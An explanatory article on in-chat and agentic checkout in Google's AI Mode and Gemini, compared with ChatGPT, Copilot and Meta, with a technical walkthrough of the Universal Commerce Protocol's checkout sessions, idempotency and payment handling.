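# Instant checkout in Gemini and Google's AI Mode with Walmart, Wayfair and other retailers

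## Buying inside an AI assistant before January 2026

A shopper can ask AI Mode, the part of Google Search that answers in conversation instead of with a list of links, for "a modern, stylish rug for a high-traffic dining room" that is easy to clean. This example comes from Google's announcement of 11 January 2026, *New tech and tools for retailers to succeed*. AI Mode responds with pictures of rugs, their prices, reviews and stock, or with a table comparing a few of them. The shopper could also ask the Gemini app, Google's AI assistant. Both use the Shopping Graph, a Google database of more than 50 billion product listings. Google refreshes 2 billion of those every hour, according to Srinivasan (2025), the company's head of ads and commerce, in *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping*.

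A shopper who chooses a rug from Wayfair, the online furniture retailer, can buy it in two ways. With a click-out, the shopper follows a link from the assistant to Wayfair's site and pays there. With in-chat checkout, which companies also call native or instant checkout, the shopper pays inside the assistant and never opens Wayfair's site. Either way, the retailer normally remains the merchant of record, the business that legally makes the sale and is responsible for it, so the shopper would contact Wayfair if the rug arrived torn. Google sometimes calls this the "seller of record".

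Much of the argument about in-chat checkout is about the conversion rate, the share of shoppers who go on to buy, which means little without knowing which shoppers it counts. If an assistant shows a rug to 1,000 people, 50 of them click through to the retailer's site and 10 of those buy it, the conversion rate is 1% among people who saw the rug and 20% among those who visited the site.

Agentic commerce is the umbrella term for shopping in which an AI system does some of the finding, choosing or buying for a person. Companies use it loosely. Forrester's *Manage The Emerging Costs Of Agentic Commerce* criticizes people for applying the term to agents that are mostly assistive. Ordinary in-chat purchases largely fit that description, since the shopper picks the product, presses the button and confirms the payment, while the software finds the candidates and sends the details to the shop.

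### What retailers, assistant owners and shoppers want

Retailers want the sale first, and Google told them that instant checkout would help them "capture sales and avoid abandoned carts". They also want memberships, repeat orders, the chance to suggest extra items at checkout, and data on how people shop. A retailer's own site records what shoppers view, compare and abandon, but AI News pointed out that the retailer never sees this if it all happens in another company's assistant. American Banker's *Retailers like agentic shopping more than AI payments* reported that brands were keen on AI as a way for people to discover their products but much warier of in-chat payment, because checkout is their last point of contact with the buyer.

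Assistant owners answer this worry by pointing out that the retailer is the merchant of record, the party legally responsible for the sale. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in *The AI platform shift and the opportunity ahead for retail* that this status lets retailers "own and shape the customer relationship". This is true of the order itself, since the retailer has to know what it sold and where to send it. But the status does not by itself give the retailer access to what the shopper asked the assistant or which other products the shopper turned down. Retail Dive (2026) described retailers as pressing ahead on outside platforms despite the risk of losing direct access to customers and control over their data.

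Shopping gives people another reason to use an AI assistant, and the assistant's owner can then earn money from advertisements or a cut of each sale. Google was testing advertisements in a pilot called Direct Offers, which let a retailer show a discount, such as 20% off, to someone asking about rugs, under the label "Sponsored deal". OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, chose to take a cut of each sale. Axios' *Microsoft turns Copilot chats into a checkout lane* (2026) said that platforms gain leverage as retailers lose their direct relationships with customers.

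Shoppers want fewer steps, and they also want recommendations that nobody has paid for, which are harder to guarantee when the assistant's operator takes a fee on sales. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) promised that product results would be "organic and unsponsored" and that items with in-chat checkout would get no preference. It also said that ChatGPT's ranking of merchants selling the same product takes into account whether each has the checkout enabled. The two statements are compatible if the first concerns which products appear and the second concerns the order of merchants for a given product. Even so, a shop that declined to pay OpenAI's fee could rank below others selling the same product.

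### Earlier checkouts on other companies' platforms

Platforms had tried to keep purchases on their own pages well before chatbots, with poor results. In August 2017, Walmart and Google announced voice shopping through Google Assistant and through Google Express, Google's shopping service. Walmart (2017) promised hundreds of thousands of items and invited customers to connect their Walmart accounts to Google, now called account linking, so that suggestions could draw on their past online and in-store purchases. For example, the Assistant would know which size and type of Tide Pods a customer had last ordered, according to Google's *Shop Walmart and more of your favorite stores, faster*. Walmart left Google Express in January 2019, according to MarTech's *Walmart doubles down on voice grocery shopping with Google Home*, but returned to Google later that year with grocery orders by voice.

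Google also ran a checkout on search listings, called Buy on Google, which it closed in the US on 26 September 2023 (Google, 2023). A spokesperson quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google To Shutter Buy On Google Program In US* (2023) called it "a small feature that a very limited number of merchants used". Google was piloting a replacement, a link that took shoppers from a listing straight to the merchant's own checkout with the product already in the cart. Google told merchants that the value of goods sold rose by 1 to 10% for those using the link, but this was its own figure and came only from merchants already in the pilot.

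Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reversed its policy more sharply. In 2023 it told every shop on the two apps to use Meta's checkout, with a deadline of 24 April 2024 for those still sending buyers to an outside site. In June 2025 it began moving shops back to their own websites, and its developer page *Seller Integration* gave 4 September 2025 as the end date for checkout in the apps. The reason Meta gave sellers, reproduced in *Meta Phases Out Native Checkout Experience For Facebook & Instagram Shops* (Morton, 2025), was that they would have "more control of the checkout experience" and spend less time setting up and maintaining a shop. For advertisers, Meta's *Migrate to Simplified Version of Shops Ads API* also links the change to better returns on ads, and says a seller's own checkout can include more payment methods, bundles and other prompts to spend more.

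Outsiders suspected further motives, though they had no evidence from inside the company. Milo McMahon, an e-commerce strategist, thought that sales tax and the other chores of running a checkout took more effort than Shops was worth to Meta. Morton wondered whether antitrust cases in Europe and the US played a part. McMahon's guess fits the workload, since Meta had to work out the tax on each order, pay sellers every few days and deal with disputes. Shopifreaks' *Stripe powers one-click checkout inside Facebook ads using saved Meta wallet credentials* (2026) reported that Meta brought back checkout inside Facebook in March 2026, this time through ads and with technology from the payments company Stripe.

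### Instant Checkout in ChatGPT

On 29 September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout. When a ChatGPT user asks for, say, gifts for a ceramics lover, products that support the feature appear with a "Buy" button. The user taps it and confirms the order, address and payment without leaving the chat. ChatGPT then sends the order to the merchant's systems using the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a standard that OpenAI developed with Stripe and published the same day. The merchant accepts or declines the order, charges the customer through its usual payment provider, ships the goods and handles support. The token used for payment works only for that merchant and that amount. OpenAI also said it would share only the information the order required, which protects shoppers' privacy but which retailers that want more customer data would object to.

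OpenAI counted more than 700 million weekly ChatGPT users, but on launch day purchases were limited to US users ordering from US Etsy sellers, one item at a time. More than a million merchants on Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, were "coming soon", and carts with several items were planned for later.

Shoppers paid nothing extra to buy through ChatGPT, but merchants paid what OpenAI called "a small fee" on each completed purchase. OpenAI did not disclose the rate, though eWeek's *You Can Now Pay for Stuff in ChatGPT* reported that it would refund the fee if the buyer returned the product. In January 2026, PYMNTS's *Shopify Merchants to Pay 4% Fee on ChatGPT Checkout Sales* attributed the 4% figure to a report in The Information, which cited a Shopify spokesperson, and OpenAI confirmed it to Forrester. The fee comes on top of Shopify's own charges, so the seller of a $200 rug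 would pay another $8. Retail Brew's *Shopify merchants have to pay an additional 4% fee if customers buy* (2026) noted that Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot were free to merchants for the time being. These terms are not much of a guide to what a retailer of Walmart's size might have negotiated.

On 14 October 2025, about two weeks after the launch, Walmart (2025) announced that its customers, and members of its warehouse chain Sam's Club, would "soon" be able to shop Walmart through ChatGPT using Instant Checkout. Doug McMillon, its chief executive at the time, said the era of "a search bar and a long list of item responses" was about to end. He expected Walmart to move past it through Sparky, its own AI shopping assistant, and partnerships such as this one. These two routes are in some tension because Walmart runs the conversation in Sparky, while OpenAI runs it in ChatGPT.

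The language also ran well ahead of the product. Walmart wrote of AI that "learns, plans and predicts", while Instant Checkout at that point sold single items to people who had asked for them. The announcement gave no start date, no number of products and no terms on fees or data. (When Walmart did disclose results, in March 2026, products sold inside ChatGPT had converted at about a third of the rate of click-outs, as PPC Land reported.)

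### Google's agentic checkout

Google had previewed its own feature in May 2025 and began rolling it out on 13 November under the name agentic checkout. Suppose the dining-room rug costs $250 at Wayfair and the shopper is willing to pay $200. On the listing, the shopper taps "Track price", chooses the size and colour, and enters $200 as the target price. Google then tracks the price, perhaps for weeks. When it falls to $200 or below, the shopper gets an email or a phone notification with an estimate of the full cost, since the target excludes shipping and tax. Tapping the notification opens a review page with the old price, the new price, the target, the delivery address and the payment method.

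The price drop triggers only the alert, and Google buys nothing until the shopper taps "Buy for me with GPay". An AI agent then visits Wayfair's website, checks that the price still matches the amount the shopper approved, and pays. If the price has gone up, the purchase fails and the shopper owes nothing, according to Google's help page. Promo codes and loyalty rewards do not work, which is a drawback for shoppers waiting for a bargain.

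The shopper pays Wayfair with a card saved in Google Pay, Google's payment service. The help page mentions no fee to Google from either party. Wayfair sets the price, ships the rug and accepts returns. Google at first told shoppers to contact Google if the agent bought the wrong item, but by June 2026 it had rewritten that instruction to send them to the merchant instead.

A shopper who presses a buy button in ChatGPT is in the middle of a conversation and wants the item now. ChatGPT passes the order directly to the merchant's system without opening a web page, whereas Google's agent buys through the same site a human customer would use. In its later guidance to merchants, Google distinguishes agentic checkout, which buys on the merchant's website, from the buy button announced in January 2026, which completes the sale on Google's own pages through an open standard called the Universal Commerce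 Protocol. The June 2026 help page no longer keeps the terms separate. It drops the price-tracking steps and extends the name "agentic checkout" to purchases within Gemini and AI Mode. The November version appealed to retailers because the sale still took place on their own sites, although showing add-ons such as a rug pad to a software agent is of little use.

The first eligible sellers were Wayfair, Chewy, Quince and some Shopify merchants, all in the US, and the feature appeared in Search, including AI Mode. The Gemini app gained product listings, comparison tables, prices and places to buy the same day, but in December shoppers still had to leave the app to pay.

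### Copilot Checkout

Microsoft followed on 8 January 2026 with Copilot Checkout, which lets shoppers buy within a chat in its assistant, Copilot. Microsoft's *Conversations that Convert* (2026) listed Urban Outfitters, Anthropologie, Ashley Furniture and Etsy sellers as available at launch and said the feature was "beginning to roll out" in the US on Copilot's website. PayPal (2026) said it would bring in merchants' inventory and handle guest checkout and card payments. Shopify and Stripe were the other partners. The retailer is again the merchant of record, and Microsoft made shops a broader promise than OpenAI had: "You own the transaction, the customer data, and the relationship." Microsoft did not say whether the customer data includes the conversation that led to the sale.

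Most merchants had to apply, but Microsoft would enrol Shopify merchants automatically after an opt-out period. This would add shops to the assistant quickly, but it makes the number of participating merchants a weak sign of how many wanted to join.

Microsoft also said that shopping journeys that included Copilot led to 53% more purchases within 30 minutes than journeys without it, and were 194% more likely to end in a purchase when the shopper already intended to buy. The footnote cites internal data from August 2025, five months before Copilot Checkout existed, so the figures cannot show the effect of the new checkout. People who ask an assistant about a product may also have already been closer to buying it. Microsoft planned live demonstrations at the National Retail Federation's conference, which opened on 11 January and also had Pichai on its programme.

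## What Google and the retailers announced on 11 January 2026

The National Retail Federation, the trade association of US retailers, opened its annual convention in New York. The federation expected about 40,000 people, according to LexisNexis' *Google teams up with Walmart and other retailers to enable shopping*. Pichai told the audience, "Soon you'll see a buy button directly on Google surfaces." John Furner, who was about to become Walmart's chief executive, also appeared on stage.

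Google gave no date for the checkout button, but that day it released the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an open standard through which an AI system and a store exchange product, cart, payment and order data. Pichai described UCP as "available starting today", which mattered more to developers than to shoppers. A shared standard lets each company build its own side once, whereas five assistants and 100 shops might otherwise need as many as 500 separate connections. Srinivasan said at a press briefing, covered in Retail TouchPoints' *Google Launches Direct Checkout in Search, Gemini*, that UCP sits between the assistant and the retailer's own systems, and that each business chooses which UCP functions to turn on.

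### Where the button would appear, and for whom

Google said the button would appear on "eligible" product listings from US retailers, in AI Mode and in the Gemini app. In its answers to developers' questions, Google said this included Gemini on both the web and phones, and that it planned to add other places later. Etsy said its buyers had to be in the US and logged in to Google (Digital Commerce 360, 2026). Walmart (2026) mentioned Gemini but not AI Mode.

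On its help page for merchants, Google describes an early-access programme for "select merchants", who fill in a form and then do the technical work to add a "Buy" button. The button appears only on listings the merchant has tagged for it, so a shopper comparing rugs might see it on some and ordinary links on others.

Google named Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart as co-developers of UCP. More than 20 other companies had endorsed it, including Best Buy, Macy's, The Home Depot, Flipkart, Zalando, Adyen, American Express, Mastercard, Stripe and Visa. Endorsing the standard did not commit a company to selling through Gemini. Of those ten, the last five are payment companies with no goods to sell, and Flipkart and Zalando are retailers in India and Europe, where Google was not yet offering the checkout. PPC Land considered Amazon the most important absentee.

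It is not clear how the five shared the work. Shopify's *The agentic commerce platform* (2026) describes UCP as "co-developed by Shopify and Google" and does not mention the other four.

### What Google promised, and when

The announcements mix things that were ready with things that were months away. The table gives the wording for each.

| Promise | Status on 11 January | Source |
|---|---|---|
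| UCP, for developers | "available starting today" | Pichai |
| Checkout in AI Mode and the Gemini app | "soon" | Google |
| Payment with Google Pay, using details "already saved in Google Wallet" | Part of the checkout, with no separate date | Google |
| Payment with PayPal | "soon" | Google |
| Retailers' legal role in the sale | They "remain the seller of record" | Google |
| Expansion abroad | "In the coming months" | Google |
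| Loyalty rewards, related products and custom shopping experiences | "In the coming months" | Google |
| Walmart and Sam's Club in Gemini | "plans to launch", first in the US and "internationally thereafter" | Walmart |
| Business Agent | "live starting tomorrow" | Google |

Pichai's example included features that were not planned for the first version. He described a shopper looking for a suitcase from Monos, a luggage brand. The retailer could offer a "new member" price or sign the shopper up to its loyalty programme on the spot, suggest packing cubes at checkout to a returning customer, and take payment in a few taps. Of these, Google promised only the payment for "soon". Its written announcement listed loyalty rewards and related products, such as the packing cubes, among the later features.

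The checkout would start with Google Pay alone, although the LexisNexis story mentioned "a range of payment providers". Google told American Banker that UCP itself can work with any provider of payment details (*Google unveils new agentic commerce protocol for retailers*), so the restriction applied to Google's first product and not to the standard.

Business Agent is a chat in Search that answers questions about a retailer's products in the brand's voice. It was the only shopping feature with a firm start date, 12 January, and was to start with retailers including Lowe's, Michael's, Poshmark and Reebok. None of these four co-developed UCP. Shoppers could not yet buy through Business Agent, but Google promised direct purchases "in the coming months", along with tools for retailers to train the agent on their own data.

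### Whether anyone could buy from Walmart or Target that day

Some of the trade press reported the checkout as if it were already working. PPC Land wrote that Target and Walmart had announced integrations that "allow consumers to browse inventory and complete purchases" inside Gemini and AI Mode, and called them the first major retail implementations of UCP. Chain Store Age reported in *Wayfair partners with Google to boost agentic AI commerce* that Wayfair shoppers "can now pay" without leaving Google. Retail TouchPoints put the line "Checkout has arrived on Google" above an article saying that shoppers "will soon be able to" use it. Android Authority's *Google’s new checkout protocol lets you buy products* (2026) switched between the present and future tense.

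The companies' own statements described the checkout as still to come. Walmart and Google wrote that they "share plans to launch" the experience, and Pichai said in the same release that customers would "soon" have it. David Guggina, Walmart's US e-commerce chief, said in an interview that purchases would start "in the coming months" (Kang, 2026, *Walmart teams with Alphabet for AI-assisted shopping on Gemini*). ConsumerAffairs' *Target and Google are changing how you shop* gives Target's wording as "Starting soon", and Wayfair also wrote "soon". Furner and Pichai gave no launch date on stage, according to The American Bazaar.

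In its next statement, on 11 February, Google wrote that checkout was "rolling out now" for Etsy and Wayfair, "with Shopify, Target, and Walmart coming soon", as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Launches UCP-Powered Checkout* (2026). So a month after the convention, Google did not yet count Walmart or Target as live.

PPC Land's article is weak evidence against this. It attributes to Target a sentence from Walmart's release about "the familiar Walmart and Sam's environments", dates UCP to December 2025, and later describes the implementations as "launching in early 2026". Chain Store Age's error may be more understandable, because Wayfair was already part of a different feature, Google's price-tracking checkout of November 2025.

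Target's fact sheet can mislead in the same way. Target (2026) updated it on 18 June to say that shoppers can "now" buy in Search and Gemini, but that is not evidence of what worked in January.

### What the retailers planned to sell, and why they joined

Walmart gave the clearest account of what would be on sale. Guggina told Kang that the selection would include clothing, consumables, entertainment and food from Walmart and Sam's Club. At first, it would exclude fresh and frozen items, as well as marketplace items, which other companies sell through Walmart's site. Walmart's release promoted delivery of local products in as little as 30 minutes, but shoppers could not have ordered fresh food such as milk through the first version.

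Target gave the example of a shopper who asks Gemini for "cute and affordable floral leggings, in a light color" to wear to the gym, then buys a pair from Target in the same chat. PPC Land noted that Target gave no delivery times and did not say whether the feature would use data from Target Circle, its loyalty programme. Prat Vemana, Target's chief information and product officer, said the decision was about making shopping easier "wherever our guests are". Target later reported that its traffic from AI services rose 2,000% year on year in the first quarter of 2026, against nearly 400% for retail sites overall. It did not give the starting level, so the rise could be from a very small base.

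Wayfair used the word "eligible" but did not list products or exclusions. Its reasons concerned accuracy more than speed. Furniture is a "high-consideration" purchase, meaning that people take a long time to decide, and Wayfair wrote that conversations with AI away from its own site increasingly shape those decisions. It wanted what shoppers see in those conversations to be as reliable as its own pages, and it saw a shared standard as the way to achieve this. Fiona Tan, its chief technology officer, told Google Cloud that Wayfair's customers were still shopping on its platforms, "but they're also now using AI platforms". Wayfair was also the most cautious of the group, calling agentic commerce "still in its early stages".

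Etsy promised only that shoppers could buy "some items", Digital Commerce 360 reported. Its chief product and technology officer, Rafe Colburn, argued that language models help people find things by describing them, which should suit a marketplace full of unusual goods. He hoped the new channels would in time "drive purchase frequency and growth" for Etsy and its sellers. Etsy already sold through ChatGPT and Copilot when it joined Google's effort.

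Shopify's position is different because it mostly sells software to shops, and each new place to sell gives shops another reason to pay for it. Its interest in UCP therefore extends well beyond Google. Shopify wrote that selling in AI Mode and Gemini was "rolling out soon" and named Monos, Gymshark and Everlane among the brands that would take part. Merchants would manage these sales from the same Shopify control panel as those in ChatGPT and Copilot. On the same day, Shopify opened its product catalogue to brands whose online stores run on other companies' software, so they could also sell through AI assistants.

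Monos chief executive Victor Tam liked the idea of his brand's story appearing "at the exact moment someone is asking real questions". PYMNTS reported that Shopify planned to start making merchants' products available through the assistants' checkouts on 26 January. Availability through Google's checkout was still "coming soon" on 11 February.

### Whether Google takes a commission

Google did not mention a commission in its announcement, and Furner and Pichai did not share financial terms on stage. Search Engine Journal pointed out that Google had left out its fees, how it would share data, and how much retailers would learn about the steps leading to a sale in AI Mode.

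The Information's January report on Shopify gave the first public information about fees. According to PYMNTS's summary, sales through AI Mode and Gemini would carry no additional fee "for now", compared with OpenAI's 4%. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reports that OpenAI had pulled back from its own checkout by March.

Even with "no additional fee", Shopify merchants pay the usual processing charges, as The Paypers' *Shopify launches Agentic Storefronts across major AI platforms* noted about Shopify's later terms. The report of "no additional fee" covered only Shopify merchants, and the words "for now" leave Google free to start charging.

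Google did not explain how it benefits from offering a free checkout, but the most likely answer is advertising. Retailers already pay Google for ads, and in the same announcement it said it would keep testing ads in AI Mode, including Direct Offers discounts. The longer shoppers stay in AI Mode, the more of these ads Google can show them. Checkout on its own pages also lets Google see directly which searches and conversations end in a purchase, information it generally depends on retailers to pass back when shoppers buy on their sites.

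Google also announced dozens of new fields for product listings, for details such as answers to common questions, compatible accessories and substitutes. Retailers would fill these in to help shoppers find their products, and Google's assistants would have more information to use when making recommendations.

This was a change for Google. In 2021 an executive who has since left the company told Retail TouchPoints that it was "indifferent on where the shopping journey ends". By 2026 its rival OpenAI wanted shoppers to complete their purchases inside ChatGPT. The Information thought Google was better placed than OpenAI, because its search-advertising business had already given it product data and relationships with retailers, and many shoppers had cards saved in Google Pay. It also cautioned that nobody yet knew how many people wanted to buy things through a chatbot, especially when they were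 used to the ease of Amazon.

A free checkout also makes it easier to sign up small shops. PYMNTS reported that Shopify would make merchants' products available for purchase by default on assistants that charged no extra fee, and would ask merchants to opt in on those that charged one. A shop owner who did nothing would therefore be included in Google's checkout once it opened to Shopify merchants, but not in ChatGPT's.

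## How a purchase runs, from product listing to order

A retailer that joins Google's checkout must choose which of its products get a buy button. It does this by filling in an attribute called native_commerce for each product in Merchant Center, the Google service where shops upload product data. According to Google's *Prepare your Merchant Center account*, as it stood on 3 December 2026, the checkout part of this attribute counts as FALSE unless the retailer sets it to TRUE.

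Google does not allow the checkout button on alcohol, tobacco, weapons, medicines, subscriptions, rentals, pre-orders, used or refurbished goods, final-sale items, or anything that involves engraving, installation or freight delivery. This affects some launch partners more than others. Many Etsy sellers deal in personalized or vintage goods, and Wayfair sells furniture too big for an ordinary parcel. Wayfair could offer the button on a rolled-up rug with standard delivery, but not on a sofa with a freight charge.

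The retailer also has to enter its return policy, including the cost and time limit for returns, and at least one way for customers to reach it. Google identifies products by number when it places an order, so the numbers in Merchant Center have to match those in the store's checkout system, or the retailer has to tell Google which numbers correspond. If the rug needs a chemical warning under California's Proposition 65, the retailer writes the warning and Google shows it on the checkout screen. Google recommends sending price and stock changes as they happen, because a store that updates its listings once a night could charge a different price from the one in the listing.

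The retailer then connects its systems to Google's and tests them. The steps in Google's *How to start UCP integration in Merchant Center* include simulated orders, checks on the live system, and a contract called the UCP Program Addendum. Google's support team reviews the result before the checkout goes live.

### How the assistant and the store agree on what they can do

Suppose Gemini shows the rug and the shopper wants it. To place the order, Google's software uses the store's profile, a file the store publishes at a fixed location on its website, /.well-known/ucp. The profile lists what the store's system can do, where to send requests, and how the store accepts payment. It also contains public keys that Google can use to check that a message came from the store.

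A capability is one job that the store's system can do, such as running a checkout. An extension adds to a capability, as discounts and delivery options add to checkout. The standard checkout capability is named dev.ucp.shopping.checkout, which begins with the protocol's web domain, ucp.dev, written backwards. Any company can add a capability under its own domain in the same way, without asking a central registry. The assistant has to check that the technical description of a capability comes from the domain in its name. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining UCP* that this check proves who is making a claim, but not that anyone should act on it.

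Google publishes a profile too, and sends the store a link to it with every request. The store compares the two profiles and keeps only the capabilities that appear in both. For each one, it picks the latest version that both sides support, and drops the capability if there isn't one. It then removes any extension that belongs to a capability it didn't keep.

In the sample profiles in UCP (2026), the specification's version of 8 April, the store and the assistant both support checkout, delivery options and account linking. Only the store supports discounts and only the assistant supports order updates, so neither feature is available when the two work together. A shopper could therefore buy the rug and choose a delivery speed, but could not use a promo code, even though the store accepts codes on its own site.

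A purchase can also fail if the store and the assistant support different versions of UCP. As of September, the latest version of the specification was dated 25 August 2026, but Google's technical guide for native checkout covers the April version. If a store supported only the August version of checkout and an assistant supported only the April one, the shopper could not buy through the assistant. UCP therefore recommends that stores keep profiles for older versions available. When there is no shared version, the store can reply with a link to its own website, which turns the purchase into a click-out.

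### One bouquet, in whole cents

When the shopper presses buy, Google asks the store to open a checkout session, which is the store's record of one attempted purchase. *Under the Hood* (Handa and Gupta, 2026) demonstrates this with a made-up flower shop that developers can run on their own computers. Handa and Gupta are Google employees who work on shopping, and they published the example on the day of the January announcement.

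The assistant asks for one bouquet of red roses. The shop replies with a session number and a price of 3500, which means $35.00. The assistant then sends the discount code 10OFF. The shop recognizes it as 10% off, works out a discount of 350, and returns the new total:

3500 − 350 = 3150, or $31.50.

The assistant only passes on the discount code, and the shop calculates the discount. The shop therefore keeps control of its prices and can refuse a code that has expired or does not apply to roses.

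UCP uses whole cents because software can add and subtract whole numbers exactly, which isn't always true of decimals. Most software stores numbers in binary, and 0.1 has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. In many programming languages, 0.1 plus 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004. Errors this small seldom matter, but after several taxes and discounts they could leave two systems a cent apart, so the assistant might show $31.50 while the store charged $31.49.

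Some amounts still have to be rounded. In an example from the August version of UCP's *Checkout Capability*, a shopper buys 1.5 pounds of bananas at 79 cents a pound, which comes to 118.5 cents. The store rounds this once, to 119 cents, and the assistant has to use the store's figure instead of calculating its own.

### What happens if the connection drops

If the connection fails after the shopper pays for the roses but before the shop's reply arrives, Google cannot tell whether the shop took the order. If Google sent the order again, the shopper might get two bouquets and be charged twice.

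To prevent duplicate orders, requests carry an idempotency key, a unique label for one operation. If a store receives the same key twice, it treats the second request as a repeat and returns its first answer instead of placing another order. The copy of the specification in Agentic Portal's *Checkout Capability* requires stores to keep any key they receive for at least 24 hours. If the same key arrives with different contents, the store returns an error, since one of the two requests must be a mistake.

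The August specification adds a precaution in case the final step gets no reply. The assistant should first request the current state of the session. It may resend the identical order only if the outcome is still unclear, and it must use the original key, because the shop might treat a retry with a new key as a second order.

### The states of a checkout session

The store sets the session's state. A session is "incomplete" while something is missing, such as the delivery address, and "ready_for_complete" once the store has all it needs. If the store has accepted the order but is still processing it, the state is "complete_in_progress". It becomes "completed" when the order exists.

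A session can also end as "canceled", for instance because it expired, which happens after six hours by default. The remaining state, "requires_escalation", means the shopper must deal with the store directly. The specification's examples are choosing a delivery slot and passing an extra check on an order over $500. The assistant then sends the shopper to the store's site to finish the purchase, ideally with the cart and details intact.

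The flower shop skips most of these steps. Its checkout session is ready immediately, even though the buyer hasn't given a delivery address or a card. In Google's guide for real stores, a new session starts as incomplete.

### Paying on Google's own screen

Google's default is native checkout, in which Google displays the payment screen and the store's computers supply its contents. The assistant takes no part in the payment. Google's *Native checkout* explained in early 2026 that the assistant hands the session to an ordinary Google screen, where the shopper checks the details and submits the order. That screen follows fixed rules, whereas a language model can give different answers to the same request, so the handoff prevents the model from misreading the address or changing the quantity at the last moment.

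Google's *Native checkout REST API implementation*, the guide for the April version, uses an order for $100 running shoes and a $25 T-shirt as its example. The table shows the messages between Google and the store.

| Shopper's action | What Google sends the store | What the store returns |
|---|---|---|
| Presses "Buy now" | Product numbers, quantities, language, and the city, state and ZIP code | Prices, fees, estimated tax, delivery options and accepted payment methods |
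| Changes the delivery address | The new city, state and ZIP code | A new total and new delivery options |
| Presses "Pay with GPay" | Name, email, phone number and full delivery address | The final total and "ready_for_complete" |
| Nothing further | Payment token, billing address, card brand, last four digits and fraud signals | Order number, a link to the order and "completed" |

At first the delivery address is in Sunnyvale, California. The store adds $5.49 in fees, $5.00 for shipping and $10.50 in estimated tax to the $125 of goods, for a total of $145.99. When the shopper switches to an address in nearby Mountain View, shipping rises to $6.00 and tax to $11.20, bringing the total to $147.69. Google has to request the total from the store each time, because only the store knows its delivery charges and how it calculates tax.

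When the shopper presses "Pay with GPay", Google sends the store the full address. It sends the means of payment in a second request, only after the store confirms the total. If the store still needs something, such as an email address, it can refuse to complete the order and ask for it.

### The card and the company that charges it

UCP separates the payment instrument from the payment handler. The instrument is what the shopper pays with, such as a Visa card ending in 1234. The handler is the system that collects the card details and gets them processed, such as Google Pay or Shop Pay, Shopify's equivalent. The same Visa card could go through Google Pay at one store and Shop Pay at another. Because the two are separate, a payment company can add its own handler without anyone rewriting the rest of the checkout.

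The store's Google Pay settings identify its payment processor (the company that charges cards for the store) and its account with that processor. An early example in Google's guide uses Stripe. When the shopper pays, Google Pay supplies an encrypted token containing payment data. The store passes the token to the processor, which uses it to charge the card. If the charge fails, the store can report the problem and let the shopper try another card.

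Google's help page, published on 2 March 2026, describes the payment credentials as "standard Funding Primary Account Numbers", meaning actual card numbers. Phone payments often use a substitute number, which is less useful to a thief. In July, Google still described the credentials the same way and said it might support more forms of payment later.

A store that relies on a processor in this way does not have to open the token itself. Under the August specification, stores can accept cards through UCP without becoming compliant with PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard. In Google's version, however, a retailer that processes cards directly must set up its own encryption and send Google proof of compliance.

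Once payment succeeds, the store creates the order, emails the shopper a confirmation and ships the goods. Its warehouse can handle the purchase like any other online order. The store also sends Google updates on the order's status.

### The store's own checkout inside the assistant

In native checkout, the store sets the prices, fees and delivery options, applies its own rules, and can stop an order. Google controls how the screen looks and the order in which the shopper sees things, but the August specification lets a store require the assistant to show a warning, such as one about nuts, next to the product without hiding it. An assistant that cannot do this must send the shopper to the store's own page.

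The alternative is embedded checkout, which shows the store's own checkout page in a frame inside Gemini or AI Mode. The store keeps its design and can include steps that native checkout cannot handle, such as complicated customization. Google's *Embedded checkout* recommends it for products that need such steps. Handa and Gupta presented it in January as a way to keep "a fully customized checkout experience from day one", but Google elsewhere limits it to "specific, approved merchants". Most retailers will therefore probably use Google's screen.

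Even in the frame, the store can let Google handle some tasks. Under UCP's *Checkout Capability*, the August rules for embedded pages, the store lists the tasks it is willing to hand over. Google asks for some of them, and the page confirms which requests it accepts. For example, a furniture shop might let Google Pay supply the card but keep its own address form because it needs to ask about stairs and lifts. If it hands over the card step, it must hide its own card form so that the shopper does not see two.

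Google also sets conditions for the checkout page. The store must remove links that lead out of the checkout, such as "Continue Shopping", except those for card verification and outside payment services. Google releases a payment token only after the shopper clicks or taps, so the page cannot request one on its own. The page must also work in a temporary private session, so a shopper who is logged in to the store's website may not be logged in inside the frame. Account linking can address this by letting Google send the store proof of the shopper's identity.

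### What each company learns about the shopper

By the end of a native purchase, the store has roughly the information it would get from a guest checkout on its own website, including the shopper's name, contact details, addresses and order. Google also sends it fraud signals, such as the shopper's IP address and fields for the results of the card's security-code and address checks.

The store learns much less about a shopper who backs out before pressing "Pay with GPay". Until then, according to Google's guide, it receives only a city, state and ZIP code. Online stores often email people who abandon a cart, but here the store would have no email address. A shopper who presses the button and then runs into a problem has already shared their full details, even if the order never goes through.

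Google's sample requests include nothing from the conversation that led to the purchase. UCP's August specification allows an assistant to include a short description of what the shopper wants, such as "looking for a gift under $50", to help the store with recommendations. Google's examples use that part of the message only to give the shopper's language. A store could suggest a washable rug if it knew the rug was for a dining room with small children, but the messages in Google's guide would give it only the product number.

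Google sees the conversation and the purchase, and it can follow the order afterwards through the status updates. Google tells retailers that they keep "full ownership" of their customer relationships and data, and that its own standard privacy practices apply to the interaction. These promises are compatible, but Google may still have a copy of the order data that a store owns.

The payment processor needs the payment token, the amount and the identity of the store. It doesn't need to know that the shopper bought a rug, though the store may choose to tell it. Some processors offer to do more. In a UCP service from Adyen, a Dutch payment company, an assistant opens the checkout session with Adyen, which checks stock, tax and shipping with the store and so learns about the goods too. In Google's guide, Google contacts the store directly.

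When a shopper links a store account, the store can connect the order to past purchases and loyalty benefits. The shopper authorizes the link through OAuth, a widely used system that lets one service act on a user's account at another without receiving the password. The August specification also lets a store show a linked shopper the cards saved in that account without sending the full card numbers to the assistant.

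### Returns, wrong orders and disputed charges

The store is the merchant of record, so it handles returns and decides on refunds under its own policy and the law. Google shows that policy on the checkout screen and puts a "Contact Merchant" link on the confirmation page.

A checkout session cannot be changed once it is completed, so a shopper who notices afterwards that they ordered a blue rug instead of a green one has to ask the store to change or cancel the order. Google tries to prevent such mistakes by asking retailers for structured data on sizes and colours, which it uses to build the selector where shoppers choose between them.

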